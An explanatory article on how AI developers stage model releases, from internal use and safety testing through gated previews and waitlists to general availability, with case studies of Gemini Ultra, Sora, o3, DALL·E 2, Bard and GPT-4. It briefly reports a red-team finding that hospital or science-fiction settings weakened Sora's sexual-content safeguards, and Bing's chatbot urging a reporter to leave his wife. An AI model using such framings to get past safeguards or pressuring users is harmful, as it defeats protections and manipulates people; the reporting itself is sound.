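# When is an AI model released? Trusted testers, waitlists, gated previews and staged rollouts

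## What stages lie between a trained model and general availability?

Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually release an AI model in steps. After training the model, they have their own staff use it, then give access to outside testers and selected customers, and later let anyone sign up. Weeks or months can pass between steps, and people may use "release date" to mean almost any of them.

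The choice affects any estimate of how long a developer has a capability before outsiders can use, study or prepare for it. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, guessed that working at a leading developer gives someone about as much information as seeing 2.5 months into the future. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 essay, predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Both figures could be right, because Buck was estimating what outsiders know and the essay is about what they can run, but either kind of estimate needs a start date and an end date.

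### The stages in order

A developer that took every step in turn would pass through nine stages.

| Stage | Who has access | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The staff who train and evaluate the model | Usually nothing |
| Internal use | The developer's wider staff | Little, until the developer publishes something or a leak occurs |
| Outside safety testing | Government institutes and evaluation groups, under agreement | Usually nothing until launch, when test reports appear |
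| Trusted testers and partners | People and organisations the developer picks | Calls for applicants, passing remarks by executives |
| Gated preview | Approved organisations or users, with no open sign-up | The announcement, the entry conditions, published test scores |
| Waitlist | Whoever the developer has let in from an open queue | The queue, and the accounts of people already admitted |
| Paid tier | Anyone who buys the right plan | The model itself, at a price |
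| Country-by-country launch | People in the countries on the developer's list | The list; the model itself only from inside those countries |
| General availability | Anyone in a supported country, free or paying, without selection | The model itself, within its usage limits and safeguards |

Training has no single end date, because developers first pre-train a model on a large body of data and then fine-tune it into a usable assistant, saving working copies as they go. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck. Nobody outside the company could have known at the time when pre-training ended.

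Internal use often begins while this work is still going on. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model, according to its *System Card* (2026), a published report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Developers rarely publish such exact dates, and they tend to do so late. Outsiders learned of Mythos in March, after Anthropic accidentally made a draft blog post public, Fortune (2026) reported.

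Researchers also disagree about what internal deployment is. Much of the literature reserves the term for systems that only the developer can use, so the stage ends when the first outsider gets access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too. Their definition suits a regulator concerned with what the model is doing, but the older one is more useful for measuring a delay because it gives the stage an end. Charnock and colleagues also point out that California's SB 53 has developers submit quarterly summaries of their risk assessments for internal use but does not specify which facts about those deployments should become public.

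Some models may never get past internal use. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on what developers would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected developers to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. These are the expectations of a small sample, but a model of this kind might never have a release date.

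Outside safety testing is better documented, though only afterwards. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published access periods with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. METR, a group that evaluates what AI systems can do, received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 28 days before OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. These figures are limited because many developers disclose no duration, a tester with access for a week may not spend the week testing, and the version tested can differ from the one later sold.

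Google's launches in 2026 illustrate most of the later stages. In June, Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* reported that the company had invited "power users" to apply for a limited number of places in a trusted-tester programme to try unreleased Gemini app features. On 28 October, Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and gave it to "a subset of cyber defenders". Developers, businesses and consumers would follow "as soon as possible", with no date set, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Google planned to widen this gated preview through a scheme for vetted organisations. Its conditions, set out in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, include a background check on each applicant, use by internal security teams only, and a ban on passing access to anyone else. *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* (Park, 2026)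 noted that Genie 4, a system announced the same day that generates simulated environments, had a waitlist.

Thirteen days later Google put Carbon on sale. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that using the model in the app required a subscription, which started at $100 a month in the United States. Programmers could call the model from their own software through an API for $2 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). In Google Search, subscribers also had to be 18 or over and in a supported country. Google gave no date for bringing Carbon to its cheaper plans.

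Carbon had reached general availability by the definition in the table, because anyone in a supported country could pay and start using it, and Google no longer chose who got in. Moon (2026) went slightly further in the headline, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*, though people with free accounts still had no access. A paid launch can therefore be general availability or a stage before it, depending on whether the developer sells to everyone willing to pay.

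### Announcements, skipped stages and reversals

The announcement date is the day the developer publicly presents a model, and it has no fixed place in the sequence. 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reports that Google mentioned Gemini 4 by name in July 2026, when it described work on its next generation of models as its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". Google presented Gemini Ultra before the public could use it, and OpenAI did the same with Sora.

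Buck counts ten months during which OpenAI kept its reasoning model o1 to itself, from November 2023 to September 2024. The count starts in November 2023 because a project called Q* existed by then, but OpenAI may well not have had a finished model to withhold until later.

Stages also overlap. Red teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, according to miclchen's compilation, although OpenAI launched it on 13 May. Developers can skip a waitlist or a gated preview, and they can withdraw public access after granting it. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* recalled that Anthropic's Fable model was up for only "the day or so" on its first public release. Leaks can also disrupt a developer's plans. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and to publish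 the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

A model can be at different stages in different products and countries on the same day. When Google announced the first Gemini models on 6 December 2023, a fine-tuned version of Gemini Pro was already available in Bard, Google's chatbot. *Learn more about Gemini, our most capable AI model* (Google, 2023) gave 13 December as the date programmers would get access through the API. Gemini Pro's release date was therefore 6 December for some Bard users, 13 December for programmers, and another date for people in countries where Bard had not yet received the upgrade.

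The model that reaches general availability may not be the one the developer first trained. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views* expected developers to train a large model, keep it in-house, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, meaning models that learn from the large one's outputs. If a developer did that, outsiders could learn little from the cheaper model's launch date about when, or whether, they had gained access to the original's abilities.

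### Measuring a lag

A lag is the number of days between two dated events in a model's history:

lag = date of the later event − date of the earlier event

Everything depends on the two events. Suppose a developer's staff start using an invented model, Heron, on 2 March. Outside safety testers receive it on 6 April. The developer announces Heron on 20 April and opens a gated preview the same day, and on 15 June anyone can buy access. With internal use as the start, three lags follow:

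- Outsiders could study Heron after 35 days, when the testers received it.
- They could prepare for it after 49 days, when the announcement told them it existed.
- The general public could use it after 105 days.

All three accurately describe the same model. A headline that reported "105 days in secret" would still be wrong, because testers had Heron for the last 70 of those days and the public knew about it for the last 56. Moving the start date has as large an effect. The public waited 56 days from the announcement, a little over half of the 105.

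The 35-day figure is the one most likely to make a developer look good. Another commenter on *Model access for third-parties* distinguished using a model to get work done from studying it, which may require retraining it or looking at its internal activity. First outside access is the first day anyone outside the developer can use the model for any purpose. It doesn't guarantee that either activity is possible, since a tester who gets a chat window for three days counts as having access.

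### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

Releasing a language model in deliberate steps goes back to OpenAI's GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which OpenAI published on 14 February 2019, described a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). OpenAI withheld that model for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, and published a much smaller version instead. In May it released a medium-sized version and called the policy "staged release", defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The pauses were meant to give people time to assess each model and discuss its effects on society. OpenAI released a larger version in August and the full model on 5 November, when The Next Web covered it in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

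The small version of GPT-2 was published the day the model was announced, and the full version 264 days later. Partners in AI and security research gained access to the full model in May, so the lag for GPT-2 also depends on which version and which users are meant.

Each of OpenAI's stages gave the public a bigger model, whereas a modern staged rollout usually gives the same model to progressively wider groups. OpenAI's sharing with partners resembled a gated preview.

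Other groups replicated GPT-2 during the delay. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them, though nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. A lag measures only how long one developer held one model, and others may have built an equivalent in the meantime.

Four years later Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, put GPT-2 and its successors on a common scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access:

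1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system, and they may not know it exists.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps over a period it has set.
3. Hosted: people use the model through an interface on the developer's servers.
4. Cloud-based or API: programmers can query the model from their own software and sometimes fine-tune it.
5. Downloadable: people can run the model themselves, but the developer withholds some components, such as the training data.
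6. Fully open: everything is public, training data included.

Solaiman placed each system by its original method of release, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download it. Systems can move along the scale, as OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 did when it began as a hosted service and was added to the API seven months later. A well-known system can still be fully closed, which is how Solaiman classified Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher.

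The gradient mostly describes how much of a system outsiders get, while a release timeline records who gets it and when. These can vary independently. A chatbot may be open to every adult in a hundred countries even if no one can download its model, and a developer may restrict a downloadable model to approved researchers. Solaiman treats such gating as a further choice, which a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access.

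*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access. It argues that release determines whether a component is available, but people also need the money and hardware to run it, the technical means to operate it, and a model that is useful to them, for instance in their own language. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips. Eight cost $200,000 at the paper's prices, not including servers. Most popular models are also available through someone else's servers, often with some free use, so mainly people who need to run or alter a model themselves face costs on that scale.

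## What happened when Gemini Ultra, Sora and o3 were announced before release?

Between December 2023 and December 2024, Google and OpenAI announced three prominent models that the public could not yet use. Google published test scores for Gemini Ultra 64 days before selling access to it. OpenAI presented Sora, which turns written descriptions into video, 298 days before launch, and reported scores for a reasoning model called o3 117 days before release. Both companies published the dates of these events on their own websites. OpenAI launched different versions of Sora and o3 from the ones it had announced, which makes the lags harder to interpret.

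| | Gemini Ultra | Sora | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 6 December 2023 | 15 February 2024 | 20 December 2024 |
| Outsiders with access by then | Safety testers chosen by Google | Red teamers and chosen artists | ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark |
| Launched | 8 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 |
| Days from announcement to launch | 64 | 298 | 117 |
| Who could use it at launch | Gemini Advanced subscribers in more than 150 countries | Adults paying for ChatGPT Plus or Pro, outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Team subscribers; programmers through the API |
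| Later access | API customers approved by Google | The EU, the UK and four other countries on 28 February 2025 (day 379) | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, due a week after launch (day 124) |
| Changes since the announcement | Further fine-tuning | New, faster version; shorter clips | Different model; less computing per answer; image input |
| End | Google moved Gemini Advanced to another model on 14 May 2024 | OpenAI closed the website and app on 26 April 2026 | OpenAI later removed it from ChatGPT |

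### Gemini Ultra

Google's announcement of Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, focused on its scores. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) reported that Ultra had beaten the best existing results on 30 of 32 benchmarks. It scored 90.0% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and the announcement called it the first model to outperform human experts there. Google ran the exam with a new method that let Gemini reason before answering hard questions. A chart compared Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use. Only Google and its chosen testers could have repeated the tests on Ultra.

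Google planned to widen access to Gemini Ultra in steps. Outside red teamers were already testing it, "select groups" would get it next, and developers and businesses would follow early in 2024. *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* (Hsiao, 2023) described a similar sequence for the chatbot, with a trusted-tester programme to start "soon" and a paid version called Bard Advanced to follow.

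Google kept to that schedule for chatbot users. On 8 February 2024 it renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini and began selling access to Ultra in a plan called Gemini Advanced, at $19.99 a month after a two-month free trial (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). People in more than 150 countries could subscribe without Google selecting them, so Ultra became generally available that day.

It is much less clear that developers ever got the same access. On 15 February, Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Our next-generation model*, "Today, developers and Cloud customers can begin building with 1.0 Ultra too." The same day, Google (2024) told programmers on its developer blog that Ultra was still rolling out to "select developers and partners". Google also described Ultra as generally available to its cloud customers "via allowlist", meaning to customers on an approved list. OODA Loop commented in *Google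 makes more Gemini models available to developers* (2024) that this "isn't exactly how general availability generally works".

Gemini Ultra was in a gated preview at this stage, as an exchange on Google's developer forum shows. In *How can I get access to Gemini Ultra in Vertex AI*, zer0Tokens asked whether a startup had any chance of getting on the list, after a sales representative had said only that access was for select developers and enterprises. The reply was that approvals were "at Google's discretion".

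Google may never have opened the API to everyone. Google Cloud's *Release notes archive* has an entry making the smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro generally available on 15 February 2024 but none for Ultra, though the archive stops at 29 March. Google also had little reason to open it by then, because on the day it told developers about Ultra, 15 February, it also announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which performed at about the same level and was cheaper to run. 9to5Google's *Gemini Advanced now uses 1.5 Pro as Google details more Extensions* (2024) reports that Google put 1.5 Pro into the paid chatbot on 14 May. Ultra had been subscribers' main model for 96 days, after a 64-day wait.

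### Sora

OpenAI announced Sora on the same day Google announced Gemini 1.5, and published no benchmark scores. The announcement, *Sora*, consisted mostly of sample videos. In it, OpenAI described a model that could make clips "up to a minute long" and listed its weaknesses. For example, a person could bite a cookie and leave no bite mark. OpenAI gave access that day to red teamers and some artists, designers and filmmakers. Everyone else could only watch the samples, and OpenAI gave no launch date.

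During the 298 days that followed, more than 300 early users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). In November, some of the artists briefly opened their access to the public as a protest. OpenAI changed the product in response to artists' feedback. For example, artists said visible watermarks got in the way of their work, so the company let paying users download videos without them. Red teamers in nine countries tested the product from September into December and produced more than 15,000 generations. They found that prompts set in a hospital or a science-fiction world could weaken the safeguards against sexual content, and OpenAI added further protections.

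On 9 December, OpenAI launched Sora for ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers aged 18 or over, who could make clips of up to 20 seconds (*Sora is here*, 2024). People on ChatGPT's business and education plans couldn't use it, nor could anyone in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Most users couldn't upload pictures of people.

Many people who did qualify could not get in either. ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reports that OpenAI stopped creating new Sora accounts because traffic was so heavy. Anyone in a supported country was entitled to buy access on 9 December, but someone who tried to join late that day couldn't use what they had paid for. That date still counts as the start of general availability if the test is whether OpenAI was choosing its users, since it paused new accounts for lack of capacity. The date is less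 useful to a researcher who wants to know when people could make videos.

European subscribers waited another 81 days. OpenAI opened Sora to the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Liechtenstein and Iceland on 28 February 2025, according to The Peninsula's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attributed the delay to regulation.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would shut Sora down. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the product was using a lot of computing power when every leading developer was short of it. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) gave 26 April as the end of the website and app and 24 September as the planned end of the API. When OpenAI announced the shutdown, most people were already using a successor, Sora 2, and TechInformed (2026) noted that OpenAI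 had removed the original for American users on 13 March. Those users had waited 298 days for the original after OpenAI first announced it, and then had access to it for 459 days.

Axios also wrote that the original model "debuted in early 2024", and next mentioned the separate app of September 2025. Anyone taking dates from that summary would record Sora as available about ten months before OpenAI began selling it.

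### o3

Of the three announcements, only o3's, in December 2024, included a test by an outside organisation. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. OpenAI gave it private access to o3, then invited it to present the results on 20 December, the last day of a series of daily product announcements. On 100 unpublished puzzles, o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, had scored 5%.

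OpenAI announced o3's scores without releasing a product. The software developer Simon Willison noted during the livestream that OpenAI was opening o3 for "public safety testing", which in practice meant that researchers could apply for access. VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini* reported that they had until 10 January 2025 to apply, and had to describe their past work and say which model they wanted. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* reported that researchers could sign up immediately to preview the smaller o3-mini, while o3 would follow at an unspecified date. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited successful applicants to safety research and forbade them to share their access.

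On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Team subscribers and to developers, some of whom first had to verify their organisations (OpenAI, 2025). Enterprise and education customers were to get it a week later. Free users got a smaller model, o4-mini, instead. OpenAI has since removed o3 from ChatGPT, according to a note it added to the launch post.

ARC Prize tested the released model within a week. It scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, on the same set of puzzles where the December model had scored 75.7% and 87.5%. OpenAI confirmed that these were different models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) listed what had changed:

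- OpenAI had replaced the model itself.
- The new one could take images as input, whereas the December model handled only text.
- OpenAI did not offer customers as much computing per question as it had used in December.
- It had trained the December model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. It did not directly train the released one on them, though some had probably reached it through the public internet.
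- It had fine-tuned the released model for chat and other product uses.

The 76% score in December and the 41% score in April are both labelled "low", but the label meant different things. In December, "low compute" meant that o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, using about 335,000 tokens in all. In April, "low" was a setting that made the model reason briefly. At the "high" setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned against using that figure because the puzzles answered first tended to be easier. If the missing answers count as wrong, the score is about 30%. The results show that customers could not get the December performance from the released model, but not how much of the drop came from a weaker model, less computing or less practice on similar puzzles.

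Even the cost of the December model is uncertain, because OpenAI never sold it. ARC Prize has to estimate it from the prices of other models, and its estimates have changed as it switched from one model to another. It currently estimates $26 per puzzle for the cheaper run and $4,560 for the expensive one. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the benchmark's successor, gave figures of $200 and $20,000.

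### What the lag measures when the model changes

OpenAI was open about the differences between the versions it announced and the versions it released. LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024) reproduces a post from 20 December in which the company called the model it had scored "an early version" of o3, and OpenAI's own list of that month's announcements labels the event an "o3 preview". OpenAI also said that the Sora model it launched, Sora Turbo, was a "new version" that was much faster than the one from February. But a table of release dates has one row for "o3" and one for "Sora", so it tends to omit these distinctions.

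Gemini Ultra also changed during the 64 days between its announcement and release. Google fine-tuned it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, and worked to make it safer for wide release. Almost every developer does this between announcement and launch, and if we counted the result as a new model, there would be hardly any lags to measure. It seems reasonable to treat Ultra as one model and count the 64 days as a real wait.

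For o3, the 117 days measure how long people waited for a product with that name. The figure is useful for studying whether developers deliver what they announce, but it is a poor measure of how long OpenAI kept an ability to itself. It is too short for the December model, which customers never received, and it may be too long for the April model, which OpenAI could have finished well after December.

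One way around the problem is to ignore model names and measure how long the public waited to buy the same level of performance. On 22 April 2025, 123 days after the announcement, ARC Prize described o3 at its medium setting, which scored 53%, as the strongest publicly available model it had tested. ARC Prize had still not found a model on sale that matched even the score from the cheaper December run. The lag by this measure is probably longer than 123 days, though how much longer depends on later models. However, OpenAI had trained the December model on puzzles of the same kind, and ARC Prize never tested a version without that training, so some of the performance the public was waiting for may have been skill at ARC puzzles.

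Nobody can do the same for Sora, because OpenAI published no scores for it. The only figure available at both announcement and release is the maximum clip length, which fell from a minute to 20 seconds. The wait can also be counted from September 2024, when, according to the system card, red teamers began testing the Sora product, between 70 and 99 days before launch. That is closer to the time OpenAI spent checking something like the final product, because for at least part of the time before that it was still building the faster version.

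### Advance notice and marketing

OpenAI said it announced Sora early to get feedback from outsiders and to "give the public a sense of what AI capabilities are on the ...". When it launched Sora in December, it said it was releasing the model to give society time to work out norms and safeguards. On the day it announced o3, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access, and wrote in *Early access for safety testing* that it hoped they would bring fresh perspectives to its existing tests.

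Outsiders found real faults in Sora, and feedback from artists changed the product. But the need for feedback doesn't explain much about why developers announce models before release, because people can test a model without a public announcement, as METR did with GPT-5 before its launch. An announcement does help when a developer wants applications from people it doesn't already know, as OpenAI did with o3.

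An early announcement also gives the general public notice, which is useful only if it is accurate. Sora's announcement was accurate about the kind of product that was coming. A teacher or an election official who saw the videos in February 2024 learned that convincing synthetic video was close, and had almost ten months to think about it. They could not have learned when it would arrive, or that the first clips would be a third of the advertised length. The o3 announcement was misleading as a preview of a product but much better as news about the state of the art. It showed that a model could do well on puzzles its predecessors had failed, if its developer was willing to spend enough. People who wanted to know where AI was heading needed to know that, even if OpenAI never sold the model.

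The evidence that these early announcements were marketing is circumstantial, as no developer is likely to admit trying to upstage a rival. Google's announcement of Ultra is the clearest example. It compared an unreleased model with GPT-4 and promised a paid product, and Google did not present the early timing as a service to the public. *Google banishes Bard chatbot for AI rebrand as Gemini* (Liedtke, 2024) reports that when Ultra went on sale two months later, the heads of Google and Microsoft were each insisting that their own company had the best model. On the morning of the o3 event, Willison pointed out that DeepSeek, Google and the Chinese developer Qwen had all brought out reasoning models to compete with OpenAI's. *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent* (Kahn, 2025) presented the eventual release of o3 as an attempt to stay ahead.

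The shared announcement date of Sora and Gemini 1.5 is weak evidence that OpenAI or Google was reacting to the other. Developers announce things so often that some announcements will coincide by chance, and neither company is known to have moved its date because of the other.

Competition seems the better explanation for Ultra's early announcement, while Sora and o3 look like a mixture of motives. The motive matters to anyone who hopes to rely on such announcements as warnings, even though the public gets the information in either case. A company that announces early to impress people will do so when the results are impressive and secrecy has no advantage, so a developer's silence is weak evidence that it has nothing to announce. OpenAI gave the public 298 days' notice of Sora, whereas outsiders first heard of Claude Mythos through an accidental leak.

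## How do trusted-tester programmes and waitlists work?

OpenAI used both hand-picked testers and an open waitlist for DALL·E 2 in 2022, and Google did the same for Bard in 2023.

### Who gets in, and on what terms

Most of the first people to use DALL·E 2 already had a connection to OpenAI. When the company announced the model on 6 April 2022, it limited access to 400 users. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* lists 200 employees, 165 "company friends" (board members, some Microsoft staff, and employees' friends and family), ten creatives and a few researchers. A later timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) says the preview went to "200 artists, researchers, and trusted users". That number is roughly the original 400 minus OpenAI's staff, and the description lists artists first although they had only ten places.

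OpenAI kept the number of users at 400 so that people could still review the images by hand. It conceded that choosing users this way might favour certain groups. Knowing the right people or having an audience did help. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* describes how its writer got in after musing publicly about wasting hours on the tool, when someone at OpenAI "took pity" and sent an invitation.

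Google picked far more testers for Bard. It opened the chatbot to trusted testers on 6 February 2023, the day Bard was announced. Pichai (2023) explained in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Google was using a small version of its LaMDA language model because it needed less computing power, so more people could give feedback. By 21 March, about 80,000 employees and 10,000 trusted testers had tried Bard, according to Prakash (2023) in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*. Some members of Pixel Superfans, Google's club for phone enthusiasts, also got early access, according to PhoneArena's *Here's how you can join the waitlist for early access*.

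The terms depend on what the developer is worried about. OpenAI asked early DALL·E 2 users not to share photorealistic images that included faces, and to flag anything problematic. NPR, which had preview access, reported that users could make only 50 images a day (Michigan Public, 2022). Google's Fairwind programme for cyber defenders is much stricter. KIberblick reports that its more than 650 partners must log their use of the model and use phishing-resistant sign-in. They can also arrange for Google to retain none of their data, so Google may learn less from the programme than from an ordinary test, and the programme is at least partly a way to supply defenders with the model.

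The DALL·E 2 preview produced usable feedback. By 18 May 2022, users had made more than 3 million images. Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that under 0.05% of the images people downloaded or shared had been flagged, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. Even if people had shared all 3 million images, these rates would mean fewer than about 450 confirmed violations. Users also flagged more widespread problems during the preview, and OpenAI then changed how the model drew people when the prompt did not mention race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reported that, in the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the images showed people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

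### Testing a model and putting it to work

Companies use phrases like "early access" both for letting people test a model and for letting them use it in their jobs. A tester who spends a week looking for faults helps the developer but has little effect on anyone else. When someone outside the developer uses the model for their own work, it can affect people who have never heard of it.

On 20 July 2022, OpenAI gave DALL·E 2 users the right to sell their images, including those they had made during the research preview (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Although the preview was officially for research, some artists had used it for serious creative work. Chad Nelson, for example, had designed more than 100 woodland creatures, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 extending creativity*.

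By KIberblick's dates, the security company Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find real vulnerabilities on 19 August 2026, 55 days before Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October. Wiz isn't a typical outsider, since Google agreed to buy it in 2025. But Argon's abilities already mattered to anyone running the affected software, even though they couldn't yet try the model themselves.

The first day of real use is therefore a better marker than the first day of testing when a study measures how long the public waited for a capability. It is also harder to find, because developers often publish the date a preview began but rarely say when they first allowed testers to rely on the results.

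### How three waitlists emptied

The table counts days from each announcement. A "typical user" means someone near the middle of the line of people who eventually got in.

| | DALL·E 2 | Bard | GPT-4 API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 6 April 2022 | 6 February 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| First outside user | Day 0 | Day 0 | Before the announcement |
| First people admitted from the waitlist | Day 42 | Day 43 | Day 0, for some developers |
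| Typical user | Between day 105 and day 175 | Unknown; day 93 at the earliest in most countries | Unknown |
| Open access | Day 175 | Day 93, outside the EU | Day 114 for existing paying customers; planned by day 139 for new ones |

On 18 May, OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the DALL·E 2 waitlist, or about 9,000 by 20 July. It then announced that it would invite a million people "over the coming weeks", which would have taken 19 years at the old rate. OpenAI dropped the waitlist on 28 September, according to Silicon Republic's *DALL-E is now available to everyone without a waitlist* (2022). By then 1.5 million people were using the model. Nearly all of them must have joined after 20 July, so the typical user got access at least 105 days after OpenAI announced the model, even though the first outsiders had access immediately.

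Jang had said that OpenAI would admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safety system. That confidence probably contributed to the jump in July, but money seems to have mattered too. OpenAI started charging for extra images the same day, and wrote in its timeline that pricing "enabled onboarding over 1 million users". The daily limit of 50 images that NPR reported was also meant to reduce the strain on OpenAI's servers.

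The timeline on OpenAI's website now gives slightly different dates, with the preview starting in March 2022, weekly admissions in April and the beta in June. An archived copy of the same page (OpenAI, 2022) gives April, May and July, which match OpenAI's dated posts from the time. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *DALLE-2 Early Access... I am not a robot! (I think!)*, also recorded 6 April as the day the model appeared. A researcher who relied on the current page would overestimate the wait by about a month.

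Bard's queue moved much faster, at least for some people. Google opened sign-ups in the United States and the UK on 21 March (Hsiao and Collins, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, 2023). It admitted people on a rolling basis, with earlier sign-ups first (Android Authority, *Get yourself on the public waitlist to try Google Bard*, 2023). Willison got access within a few hours and knew others who had too (*Google Bard is now live*, 2023). They had signed up on the first day, so we can't tell from their experience how long someone who joined the queue in April would have waited.

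Most of the world could not join the waitlist for Bard. Google removed it on 10 May and opened Bard in more than 180 countries and territories (Hsiao, 2023, *What's ahead for Bard*). For an Indian user the lag was 93 days, however quickly Google was admitting Americans. The Next Web's *Google releases Bard to the world* (2023) noted that EU countries were not on the list of countries. Shortly before the opening, Google had also moved Bard from LaMDA to a far more capable model, PaLM 2, so people who got in on 10 May received a better model than the testers had tried in February.

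Unusually, GPT-4 had a waitlist only for developers, who needed it to get API access, while ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use the model from 14 March 2023, up to a message cap. AIwire (2023) reported that OpenAI expected to be severely short of capacity. Millions of developers requested API access over the next few months, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. OpenAI has not said how many it admitted during that period, so outsiders cannot work out a typical wait.

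OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to existing customers on 6 July, according to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023). OpenAI called this general availability, but customers needed a record of successful payments, and new developers were to get access by the end of the month. By the definition used here, the API became generally available only when new developers could buy it, up to 25 days later.

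This was still quick compared with GPT-3, whose API OpenAI introduced in June 2020 and opened to the public in November 2021. In *Dall-e 2 wait-list question*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user told an impatient newcomer that "1 month is nothing" and recalled waiting seven months.

### Models in use before anyone announces them

According to the table, GPT-4's first outside users had access before the announcement. Some were members of the public who did not know which model they were using. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing. It said the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT's, but did not name the model. On 14 March, a few hours after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of it.

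So people had been using a form of GPT-4 to search the web for 35 days before OpenAI announced it. The chatbot Prakash mentions, which told a reporter in February to leave his wife, was Bing's. Millions of people read about the incident, but they could not have known that it was evidence about GPT-4.

Other partners had early access too. On launch day the tutoring site Khan Academy was already using GPT-4 in its virtual tutor, and OpenAI (2023) listed Dropbox and Intercom among the organisations building products with it. This work had almost certainly begun before launch. Measured from Bing's preview, the wait for the API was 149 days rather than 114, and the gap between the first outside access and open access was probably longer still.

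A developer can also test a model in public without saying whose it is. On LMArena, a comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. In May 2024 a strong model appeared there under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". About a week later OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and an OpenAI researcher confirmed that the model on the site had been a version of GPT-4o.

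This counts as outside access, because anyone could visit the site and might get an answer from the model. But it hardly allowed real use, since visitors couldn't choose which model replied in these blind comparisons. An appearance on the site is also an unreliable guide to a model's release date. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4. Most could never have become products, so a researcher who measured a lag from the first sighting of a code name might be timing a model that Meta had discarded.

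### The Sora protest

Early access also carries a risk for the developer, because testers can share it with the public. On 26 November 2024, 13 days before OpenAI launched Sora, a group of artists in the testing programme put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that let anyone generate videos using the artists' access. About three hours later, OpenAI suspended early access for the whole programme.

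In an open letter published with the page, the group complained that hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company worth $150 billion and needed OpenAI's approval before showing anyone what they had made. The group thought the programme was more about publicity than about creative work or criticism, but said it had no objection to AI as a tool for art.

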